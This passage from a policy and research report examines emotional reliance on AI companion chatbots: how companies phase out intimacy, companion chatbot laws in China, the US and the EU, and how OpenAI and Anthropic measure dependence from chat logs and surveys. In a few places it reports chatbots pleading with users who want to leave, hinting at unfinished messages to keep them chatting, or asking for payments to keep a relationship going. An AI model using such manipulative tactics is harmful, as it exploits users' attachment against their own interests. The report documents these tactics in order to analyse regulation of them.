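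A company could limit intimacy gradually with or without telling users. Character.AI reduced the time teenagers could spend chatting on a schedule it had announced. No published trial compares such a gradual reduction with an abrupt end. A company could also make a chatbot slightly less affectionate each week without announcing it, which would avoid a sudden protest but might leave users wondering for months what had changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of the community's discussions about models concerned personality drift within supposedly stable versions, and it describes the result as chronic uncertainty.

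More evidence supports letting users choose, though most of it is indirect. In an experiment for the Replika paper, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 39 if they could return to the old version. When nothing had changed, the scores were 8 without that option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. The option to return therefore reduced mourning over the imagined change but did not eliminate it. The anger at the forced switch in the #Keep4o protest also supports giving users a choice.

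The option to return to an old model can also prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. A company that restores an old model should therefore say how long it will stay. After GPT-4o was restored, users who hoped a second protest would work as well as the first may have spent the extra time campaigning instead of preparing for its removal.

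Making some limits opt-in would defeat their purpose. A company can't let teenagers decide whether a rule for minors applies to them, and adults who are harmfully dependent may be the least likely to accept a limit. The company could apply other limits to new users immediately, while telling existing users when they will take effect and giving them a copy of their conversations and a chance to say goodbye. It doesn't need to wait to stop its chatbots from pleading with people who want to log off.

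## What the law requires of chatbot providers

Since 15 July 2026, companion services in China have had to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and they may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. The rule is one of 32 articles in interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued in April. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, gives the full text.

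The Chinese measures protect adults as well as children, while American states have written most of their stricter rules for minors. One reason, according to JCOTS, is that a White House executive order discouraged burdensome state laws on AI but exempted child safety. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, though the House had approved the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would set the same interval and bar states from legislating on the matters it covers, which could weaken protection in states with tighter limits.

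### Which chatbots count as companions

The nurse who tells ChatGPT about her shifts is using a general assistant, so whether a law on companion chatbots covers her conversations depends on how the law defines a companion.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. It must give "adaptive, human-like responses", be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. ChatGPT with its memory switched on probably meets this definition. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for more than that. However, Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the line between companion and functional chatbots may not always be clear, and JCOTS reports concern that the exemptions could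 cover mainstream providers.

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, is narrower. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a system is an AI companion only if it simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The article also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt however the nurse uses it.

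That argument fails under Article 48, a second New York law, which protects minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A research or efficiency tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant, which can respond on almost any topic, isn't exempt.

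China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, question-answering and educational services are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The same app can therefore be exempt when it summarises a report and covered when it plays a girlfriend. It is less clear whether the measures cover a plain assistant that someone confides in every night. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, published in a Chinese social science journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures' definitions and the uncertainty over which companies they bind. The measures don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins considers such providers unlikely to be covered (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

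The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for companion chatbots. Under Article 50, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty covers general assistants, but it may add little for someone who deliberately opens ChatGPT.

### Intervals, age rules and bans

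| Rule | In force | Notices and time limits | Age rule | Bans that bear on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Reminder after every 2 hours of continuous use | Parental consent under 14; a special mode for all minors | Inducing dependence; obstructing exit; virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Break and AI notice at least every 3 hours for minors | Applies when the operator knows the user is a minor | Sexually explicit images for minors |
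| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | Default limits for children of 1 hour at a time and 2 hours a day | Age checks, or child protections for everyone | With children: simulated romance, claims of emotion, encouraging emotional reliance |
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | AI notice at the start and at least every 3 hours | None | None |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | None | Age checks before offering the banned features | With minors: implying a relationship or emotions, flattery, using personal details from earlier sessions |
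| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI disclosure by the first interaction | None | None |

The Chinese measures also require providers to show a pop-up stating that the content comes from an AI when they notice signs of excessive dependence. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the two-hour reminder also depends on these signs, but in the translated article it depends only on continuous use. Providers must collect each user's age and the details of an emergency contact or guardian where needed. If a user appears about to attempt suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and notify that person. In 2025, OpenAI was only exploring a similar feature for adults, which would be opt-in.

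SB 243 requires much less for adults than for minors. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. For users of any age, operators must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring people to crisis services.

Adam's Law will replace SB 243's rules for minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the new law's default settings turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, with some exceptions to the memory rule for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. ChatGPT for Teens currently suggests a break after 90 minutes but lets the teenager carry on. If it counts as a companion chatbot, OpenAI will have to replace that suggestion with a limit.

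Article 48's rule on memory could hinder good redirection. Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT on Friday that she will call an old friend on Sunday. On Monday, ChatGPT is not allowed to use that information to ask how the call went, because the rule covers personal matters disclosed in any earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The restriction makes it harder for a chatbot to deepen a user's attachment to it, but it also prevents a follow-up that might help her repair the friendship.

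Other states have followed with different requirements. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 and reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Some states require notices every three hours for minors only, while others require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. These include asking for purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. This resembles the case of the woman who paid for more messages to win back a companion that had "blocked"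 her, though she was an adult.

### What a regulator can check

Some of these rules require a specific measure, such as a notice every three hours, while others forbid an outcome, such as dependence. California considered both approaches in SB 243. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to prevent engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also provided for outside audits and three-hour notices for all users. The final law has no general duty against emotional manipulation. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and dropped the repeated notices for users not known to be minors.

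A regulator can fairly easily check whether a chatbot shows a required notice. An investigator opens an account as a 14-year-old, chats for just over three hours and records whether the notice appears. People could still dispute how long a pause must last to end a "continuing" interaction, but nobody has to examine the user's life. The test doesn't show whether the notice helps.

An outcome is much harder to prove. Article 8 of the Chinese measures forbids pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. To apply it to the student who dropped her friends, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's flattery made her dependent and that her friendships suffered as a result, but her chat logs contain only her side of the quarrels. Article 10 bars providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the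 service. A provider's internal targets might prove such a goal, but a chatbot can become hard to leave without anyone having set one.

Bans on particular replies are easier to check than bans on dependence, provided their terms are clear. An investigator posing as a child can ask a chatbot to be her boyfriend and read its answer. Flattery is harder to check. New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either term (The Indian Express, *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, 2026), so praise for a good essay might break the law. California's wording refers to praise out of proportion to the context, so it at least allows praise that an essay deserves.

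Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says New York's wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", and that this could complicate enforcement (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

China's exit rule is easy to test and closely related to reliance. The service must stop when the user asks, so the chatbot can't hint that it has one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The measures list closing a window, giving a voice command and typing a keyword as ways to ask. A provider might still argue that "I think I'll log off now" is ordinary conversation rather than a request to leave.

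### Reports, penalties and enforcement

| Rule | Reports or audits | Who enforces it, and the main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures | Safety assessments at launch, after major changes and above certain user numbers | Regulators; suspension and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| California, SB 243 | Annual report from 1 July 2027 | Injured users; $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
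| California, Adam's Law | Risk assessments; first independent audit generally due by 1 January 2029, then every two years | Public prosecutors; $5,000 per child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Harmed children can also sue |
| New York, Article 47 | None | Attorney general; $15,000 a day |
| New York, Article 48 | None | Attorney general; $25,000 per violation, plus damages and destruction of data |
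| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | None under this article | National authorities; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |

SB 243's annual reports will reveal little about reliance. They cover the number of crisis referrals and the company's protocols on suicide, so a company could have thousands of harmfully dependent users without having to report anything about them. Chinese providers must assess how many users they have, how old they are and how long they use the service when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, among other occasions. These figures would help a regulator find heavy use, but hours alone don't show whether a user is dependent.

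China's maximum fine is trivial for a large company, but the power to suspend a service is a stronger threat. App stores must also check a companion app's safety assessment before listing it.

Chinese companies responded by switching features off. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) reports that the companies behind the general assistants Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced in July that they were suspending custom agents. Users had built romantic partners, recreations of dead people and other characters with them. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, so the companies went further than the text required. They may have decided that checking millions of user-made characters was not worth the cost or the risk of being suspended themselves.

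In the United States, the prominent state cases rest mostly on laws other than the new chatbot laws. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that presented itself as a psychiatrist, as part of an investigation into unlicensed medical practice. Florida sued OpenAI in June for unfair and deceptive trade practices, and the eight states that sued in October relied on consumer protection law. JCOTS expects the chatbot laws to be difficult to enforce because attorneys general have few resources and many other consumer matters to pursue. Users can instead sue for themselves in California, Oregon and Washington, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, but they can't under Article 48.

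Courts may also narrow the laws. JCOTS describes an unresolved debate over whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech, or protects a user's right to receive them. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups call Article 48 unconstitutionally vague and too broad. Tech:NYC, an industry group, said that protecting children shouldn't cut them off from tools that help them learn.

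### The objection from loneliness

Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in the Chinese city of Changchun, has talked to a smart speaker every day for two years. It doesn't get impatient when she repeats herself, and she told Beijing Review that she feels more at ease with it because her children can't always be there. Critics of restrictions on chatbots worry that colder chatbots would take support away from people like her and from disabled people who see only their carers.

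Article 6 of the Chinese regulators' measures encourages providers to expand companionship for older people and support for other groups, and Article 15 requires them to give older users guidance and clear warnings about risks. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted in 杨's article, thinks users who confuse a virtual bond with a real one should get a reminder and encouragement to see other people. The article also cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions can ease loneliness but linked long-term use to anxiety and depression. That link could arise because anxious people keep using chatbots for longer.

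Three large providers withdrew custom companions from adults despite the encouragement in Article 6. The measures require providers to give advance notice, where possible, when they end a companion service, and they let users copy their chat records. A woman who had modelled a companion on her late husband could therefore keep its messages after the withdrawal but could no longer talk to it.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares China's draft measures with the earlier American laws and says that the United States lets users decide what form such relationships take, intervening only against extremes such as suicide. That is still a fairly good description of how SB 243 and Article 47 treat adults, but no longer of how New York and California treat minors. At the signing, Geo News reports, Hochul welcomed the end of minors' access to chatbots that pose as friends or romantic partners, presenting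 it as a benefit to children.

Her answer is persuasive when applied to a character that discourages a child from seeing friends, but less so for a gay teenager who has come out only to a chatbot. California lets parents relax the default settings, but that won't help him if he is hiding his sexuality from his parents. He could still ask a chatbot for advice under either state's law, but it couldn't present itself as his friend, and in New York it couldn't draw on what he had told it the day before.

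For adults, JCOTS recommends a default version without romance or simulated empathy, but users with an account could turn them on. The disabled man could then choose an affectionate chatbot, while someone like the nurse, who never set out to confide in a chatbot, would start with the default version.

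## Measuring reliance from chat logs

Log analysis runs classifiers over real conversations to find signs of emotional reliance. It covers people who would never fill in a questionnaire, and it doesn't depend on their memory. But the rates it produces vary with how the company defines those signs, how often the classifier is wrong, and whether the company counts users, conversations or messages.

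### How OpenAI's classifiers work

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers that OpenAI built for its research with the MIT Media Lab. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation.

Five top-level classifiers first check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. Most conversations about spreadsheets or homework presumably show none of these and are not analyzed further.

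The other twenty, called sub-classifiers, detect more specific signs. Twelve check the user's messages for signs such as affectionate language or distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Six check the chatbot's messages for signs such as pet names or claims to be sentient, and two check a user's message together with the reply. Each sub-classifier is linked to one or more top-level classifiers and runs only if at least one of them gives a positive result. Otherwise the researchers record a "no" without running it. This saves a lot of computing, but it can miss a worrying remark in an otherwise cheerful conversation.

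The last step is to calculate the share of each user's conversations in which a classifier fired. If the nurse had 40 conversations in a month and the classifier for seeking support fired in ten, she would score 25% for that sign.

The sub-classifier "Prefer Chatbot", for example, gives the model part of a conversation with the last message marked. The model must decide whether the user expresses in that message a preference for the chatbot over people when discussing emotions, such as by writing that the chatbot is easier to talk to than their friends. It may use earlier messages only as context and must disregard any story the user is writing. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and may answer "no" if the message is too short to judge.

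Many of the classifiers' questions use broad criteria. One example of affectionate language is "Thank you for being here", which plenty of people would write to a chatbot out of politeness. Broad criteria suit a study of affective use, most of which is harmless, but they make the classifiers a poor test for harmful dependence.

### Why long conversations collect false positives

In the standard version of the pipeline, the sub-classifiers classify each message separately, and a single "yes" flags the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a conversation of *n* messages is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

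| Messages in the conversation | Chance of at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this error makes them look more emotional than they are. Phang and colleagues propose a correction. Take a conversation with *N* judged messages, *m* of them flagged, and imagine drawing *K* of the messages at random. The adjusted score is the chance that the draw contains at least one flagged message:

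score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *K* is 10, a 100-message conversation with one flag scores 0.10 instead of 1, and one with ten flags scores 0.67. Conversations with fewer than *K* messages keep their original score of 1 or 0.

The researchers tried this correction on data from the accompanying trial. The pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same, though the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before. But a user who writes once in 100 messages that she has tried to quit and can't would also score only 0.10, even though that one message may be stronger evidence of reliance than ten endearments.

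For ordinary ChatGPT users, the researchers used a variant in which the model judged each conversation in a single query. This keeps errors from accumulating across messages, although the model still has more to misread in a long conversation.

### The ChatGPT platform study

The study of ordinary users began in late 2024 and covered over 3 million conversations, which yielded roughly 36 million classifications. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to encourage affective use. They compared heavy users with a random sample of people who used the same feature. A user counted as heavy from the first day they ranked among that day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages until the study ended. OpenAI excluded users who reported being under 18, so the results don't cover the teenagers who have prompted much of the legislation.

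Heavy users triggered the classifiers more often than the random sample. For some signs, including the chatbot's use of pet names, the rate was more than twice as high. The survey of 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 users from the random sample showed smaller differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

Heavy users differed widely from one another. The researchers limited this analysis to the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most signs, the classifier flagged fewer than 1% of most users' conversations, or none at all. It regularly flagged conversations among the top tenth of users, and for a few people it flagged more than half.

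An average across users would hide this group. If 990 of 1,000 users never trigger a classifier and the other ten trigger it in 60% of their conversations, the average rate per user is only 0.6%.

The researchers also followed heavy users for up to three months. For the roughly half who had at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or fell, and a few rose. The falling lines are weak evidence that affective use fades by itself, because people entered the group on an unusually busy day and some would probably have returned to normal whatever ChatGPT did. The rising lines are just as hard to interpret, since a divorce or a bereavement could explain them as easily as the chatbot's behaviour.

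#### Do the labels match what users say?

About 400 people answered the survey and met the English-language requirement. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the top-level classifiers more often. They also scored higher for expressing affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. The classifier results are therefore consistent with how users describe themselves.

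This is a check on affective use and only weak evidence about harm, because someone can regard ChatGPT as a friend and still spend time with family. The 400 respondents were also self-selected, since they chose to answer a pop-up on the website. The sample may underrepresent people who used voice mode, which was at first available only on phones.

The paper reports no error rates for the classifiers. OpenAI tested each one on a small set of internal examples, and Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise judgements of individual conversations. A second version used 53 classifiers, each with its own validation set, and dropped the top-level filter. The researchers ran it only on the trial data, partly because it needed much more computing.

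### A rare sign and an imperfect classifier

Using a newer definition, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible heightened attachment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, of which 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that later ones might not be directly comparable. It also said that small differences in measurement can change the result significantly when a sign is this rare.

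The table shows how many of a classifier's flags would be correct if 150 of every 100,000 users were heavily attached and the classifier found 90% of them.

| Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 135 | about 1,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 135 | about 100 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 135 | about 10 | 93% |

Even if the classifier in the first row found all 150 attached users, only 13% of its flags would be correct. Nearly all the improvement in that figure has to come from wrongly flagging fewer of the other users.

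One way to achieve this is to check every flagged user again with a second classifier. If the second classifier had the error rates in the first row and made its mistakes independently, about 122 attached users and ten others would still be flagged, so 92% of the flags would be correct. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because two language models will tend to misread the same sarcastic or fictional messages.

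The same arithmetic affects estimates of prevalence. In the first row the classifier flags 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true share. A company that knows its error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − wrong-flag rate) / (detection rate − wrong-flag rate)

With a flagged share of 1.1335%, a wrong-flag rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the formula gives an estimate of 0.15%. If the wrong-flag rate is really 1.1%, just a tenth of a percentage point higher, the estimate drops to 0.04%, about a quarter of the original.

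Small validation sets can't measure error rates this finely. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 100 ordinary conversations could still have a wrong-flag rate of about 3%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations with no wrong flags. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its classifier. If the 0.15% is simply the share of users it flagged, the wrong-flag rate can't be much above 0.15%, but a large share of those users could still have been flagged by mistake.

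### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted conversations instead of users. It defined affective conversations as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, such as interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. The study started with about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and removed those in which people mainly wanted Claude to produce content, such as stories or cover letters. Of the original 4.5 million, 131,484 (2.9%) counted as affective, and less than 0.5% were companionship or role-play.

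Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) explains how the company checked Claude's labels. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and their labels matched Claude's 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation. That is respectable agreement given that the types overlap, and the human labellers had trouble separating coaching from advice. But a sample of 100 is too small to show how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary conversation for an affective one.

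The study also found that people's language usually became slightly more positive between the start and end of a conversation. This reveals little about well-being, because the model labelling the conversations was told to rate only the tone and ignore the subject. Its instructions gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. People also tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later, so some improvement in tone is to be expected. Anthropic said it had not studied whether such conversations lead to dependency.

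#### Attachment and dependency in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues came closer to addressing that question in a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied disempowerment, which they define as holding less accurate beliefs, or making judgements or taking actions that don't fit one's own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including attachment and "reliance and dependency".

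A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The table gives paraphrased definitions and approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, with independent self-worth | Habitual checking, with normal functioning | 1 in 150 for each |
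| Moderate | A strong bond that stands in for other relationships | Distress when the AI is unavailable, and difficulty functioning without it | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | The user can't get through the day without it | 1 in 1,200 for attachment, 1 in 2,500 for dependency |

Mild attachment on this scale sounds like healthy reliance. The dependency category is broader than emotional reliance because it includes people who ask Claude to run their daily lives. One group asked Claude what to do before almost every action, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

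In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependency, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. In most of the rest, the user described some human support, but with gaps. Users with moderate or severe attachment most commonly treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and treating it as a romantic partner was also common. The vast majority of these users were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had created.

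Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs that it had actually occurred were also more common when attachment was more severe. One such sign was a user regretting having sent a message that Claude had drafted. This is only a correlation, and it depends on users returning to the same conversation to report what happened.

The ratings are less precise than they appear in the table. Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "severe" and "moderate" as agreement. The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Some conversations were wrongly flagged in another category, which covers users who treat the AI as an authority. Some of these came from programmers whose code contained comments such as "Problem solved, my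 master", and others from users who had told Claude to call *them* master.

#### A trend that may not be one

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, as did the share with the four related conditions.

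People choose which conversations to rate, and that choice can create a trend by itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about wrong answers and ten (1%) show strong attachment. If a better model reduces the complaints to 200, the same ten conversations make up 1.4% of the remaining 700, although nobody has become more attached. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and also suggest that users may have grown more comfortable disclosing vulnerability.

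### Why rates from different companies can't be compared

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a million conversations came from people who wanted perspective on what to do next, such as whether to take a job. The table compares the main figures.

| Product and date | What the company looked for | Counted as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
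| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | Messages | 0.03% |
| Claude, April 2025 | Affective conversation | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Claude, December 2025 | Mild attachment | Conversations | 0.7% |
| Claude, December 2025 | Severe attachment | Conversations | 0.08% |
| Claude, April 2026 | Seeking personal guidance | Conversations | 6% |

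The Claude figure counts conversations and the ChatGPT figure counts people, so they don't show that severe attachment is half as common on Claude as heightened attachment is on ChatGPT. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations of ten messages in a week, and two of them each show attachment in five messages spread over three conversations. Those two people produce a rate of 0.2% of users, 0.06% of conversations and 0.01% of messages. A longer period would also raise the share of users, because more people would have had time to show attachment at least once.

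Reported rates depend on definitions as much as on units. In one Anthropic study, raising the threshold from mild to severe attachment cuts the rate to about an eighth. The rise from 2.9% to 6% between two Anthropic studies doesn't show that emotional use of Claude doubled, because the 6% counts requests for guidance, and someone can ask for guidance on a job offer without any emotional need.

The products also differ. About 40% of the Claude conversations in the December sample involved software development, which lowers the rate of every other use. Sharma and colleagues add that models respond differently to the same request and attract different kinds of users. They published their prompts so that other companies could run them. If OpenAI ran them on ChatGPT's logs with the same labelling model and unit of counting, any remaining gap would reflect differences between the chatbots and their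 users.

### What happens outside the log

Even a classifier that labeled every message correctly would be limited to what users type, so it could still be wrong about both the widower and the student who dropped her friends. A company could use a survey to ask users about their lives offline.

Logs are also poor evidence about cause. In the preliminary data from ChatGPT, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers decided who used voice in the accompanying trial, they found no clear evidence of such a difference. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice, not because voice made them emotional.

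A company's chat logs also don't show what happens to users after they leave. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some of the people most attached to it may have taken their companion's personality to another service. ChatGPT's attachment rate would then fall, and the company could mistake their departure for an improvement in its users' health. Someone who recovered and no longer wanted a chatbot would disappear from the logs in the same way. Researchers would have to follow people across products to distinguish the two cases.

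### Privacy and outside access

Chat logs include some of the most private things people write, and the companies limit what their own staff can see. In the platform study, OpenAI's classifiers returned only labels, and no employee read the conversations. The researchers linked the labels to survey answers through an internal user identifier, which they did not connect to other information about the person. Anthropic uses Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and summarizes each group without quoting from it.

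These privacy protections make errors harder to find. When a classifier flags a conversation, nobody can read it to see whether the user was joking. Anthropic checked its labels for affective conversations against conversations that users had chosen to share, which may differ from private ones. Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that Clio's summaries did not always accurately reflect the conversations.

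Tracking individuals over time creates a similar conflict. Dependence develops over weeks, so a company that looks at each conversation separately, as Anthropic did in these studies, will miss much of it. Anthropic acknowledges that studying people over time could lead to better safeguards. But a company that does this has to keep a record of which customers seem lonely or dependent. Advertisers would value that record, and a leak would be embarrassing, even if half the labels were wrong.

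Outsiders can reuse the methods more easily than they can check the results. Both companies have published their classifier prompts, which researchers can run on public collections of chats or on donated transcripts like those Nguyen and colleagues gathered from 110 people. But verifying the 0.15% would require access to ChatGPT's logs. Even in the joint study with MIT, OpenAI staff analyzed the logs, and the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions.

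An auditor could test a company's classifier without reading any customer's messages. She could write several thousand artificial conversations, most ordinary and a few showing clear signs of dependence, and have the company run its classifier on them. She would then calculate the error rates herself from the labels the company returned. Artificial conversations are tidier than real ones, so the true error rates would probably be somewhat higher. But a regulator would at least learn whether a reported rate of 0.15% was larger than the classifier's margin of error.

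## Questionnaires and surveys that follow users over time

Questionnaires can cover what chat logs miss, including offline friendships and people who have stopped using a chatbot. Repeated questionnaires can also show what changed in someone's life while they were using a chatbot. The results depend on what the questions measure, and many of the questions researchers now ask about chatbots were written for other purposes.

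### How a scale produces a score

A psychological scale combines answers to several related statements into one number, because a bad mood or a misread word can distort any single answer. To build a scale, researchers usually write more statements than they need and have several hundred people rate them. They then run a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements, called factors, that people tend to answer alike. Each factor should reflect one underlying trait. The researchers drop statements that fit no factor and test the rest on new people.

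They also check reliability, often with Cronbach's alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*, its standardized form is:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If the average correlation between statements (*r*) is 0.5, a scale with five statements has an alpha of 0.83 and one with eleven has an alpha of 0.92. A scale can therefore look more reliable just because it is longer. A high alpha shows that the answers agree with one another, but not that they measure harm.

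*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, which used four scales. Each score is the average of a person's answers, so it has the same range as a single answer.

| Scale | Statements used | Range | Sample item, paraphrased | First made to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 | 8 | 1–4 | Feeling left out | Loneliness in general |
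| LSNS-6 | 6 | 0–5 | How many friends one could call on for help | Social networks, tested on older adults |
| ADS-9, "craving" part | 5 | 1–5 | Being unable to bear losing the chatbot | Dependence on a partner |
| PCUS | 11 | 1–5 | Having tried to cut down and failed | Excessive, compulsive use of ChatGPT |

Suppose the nurse who moved to a new city answers "sometimes" (3) to the six ULS-8 statements about isolation. She says she is "rarely" (2) outgoing and can "sometimes" (3) find company. These two statements describe the opposite of loneliness, so the researcher subtracts each answer from 5, which gives 3 and 2. Her eight scores add up to 23, for an average of about 2.9. The trial's participants averaged 2.2 at the start.

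A higher score on the LSNS-6 is better. The scale counts relatives and friends, including friends online, but doesn't measure how much time people spend with them. A husband who confides in a chatbot instead of his wife could keep most of his score, because he still sees her every day. Only his answer about how many relatives he can talk to about private matters might change.

The PCUS includes several of the stronger signs of harmful dependence, such as failed attempts to stop, lost sleep and lying to family about use. Like Anthropic's category for dependency, it covers more than emotional reliance.

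Averaging can also hide serious problems. A woman who fully agrees that she has failed to cut down and that she is losing sleep, but fully disagrees with the other nine statements, scores 1.7, which is lower than the 2.0 of a man who mildly disagrees with all eleven. An auditor should therefore look at the answers about lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down separately from the average.

Accounts of how the PCUS is scored differ. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, describes a four-point version with totals from 11 to 55, but eleven answers on a four-point scale can't add up to more than 44. Fang and colleagues give the range as 1 to 5 in their methods and 1 to 4 in one passage of their results.

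Participants couldn't say how much they needed a chatbot they hadn't yet used, so the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week. The starting level therefore includes any attachment formed during that week. The averages were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, close to the minimum of 1, so most people's scores had little room to fall.

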